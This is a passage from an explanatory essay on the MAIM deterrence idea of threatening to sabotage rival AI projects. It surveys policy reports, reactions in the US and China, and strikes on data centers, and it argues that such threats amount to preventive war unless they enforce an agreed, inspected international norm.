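No government seems to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. The closest thing to official planning is advice in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. Stokes urges the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. The options include military strikes on data centers, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He also argues that such an AI would not automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for attacking.

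The proposal drew criticism in both countries. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language outlet 华侨网, quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centers over what China might or might not do with them. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

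In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The attacks support the claim that data centers are vulnerable, even to a much weaker state. They are weak evidence that anyone could stop a leading AI project, which could have other sites and better defenses.

### Norm enforcement or preventive war

Rehman and colleagues call threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that stopping it is self-defense. Their argument would be strong if a government had announced that it would use superintelligence to subjugate others.

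But their argument does not depend on such an announcement. They say states cannot trust a rival's assurances and should therefore expect to treat its sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. A government with entirely peaceful aims would face the same attack as one bent on conquest. This is the reasoning behind preventive war in the formal models, where states attack a growing rival because of what it will be able to do. Calling it preemption is misleading, because that term usually means stopping an attack that is about to begin.

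A threat of sabotage could enforce a norm if states first agreed on conduct forbidden to all of them, including those making the threat. They might ban fully automated AI research unless inspectors are present. A developer that accepted inspection and obeyed the limits would have to be safe from attack, however strong it was. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal was closer to this model because it began with an international agreement to halt advanced AI development. He wrote that members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

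No such agreement exists, and most leading AI companies openly plan to automate their research. A state that sabotaged a rival's project today while continuing its own would be defending its position rather than a shared rule. The UN Security Council drew a similar distinction in 1981 when it unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, noting that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections.
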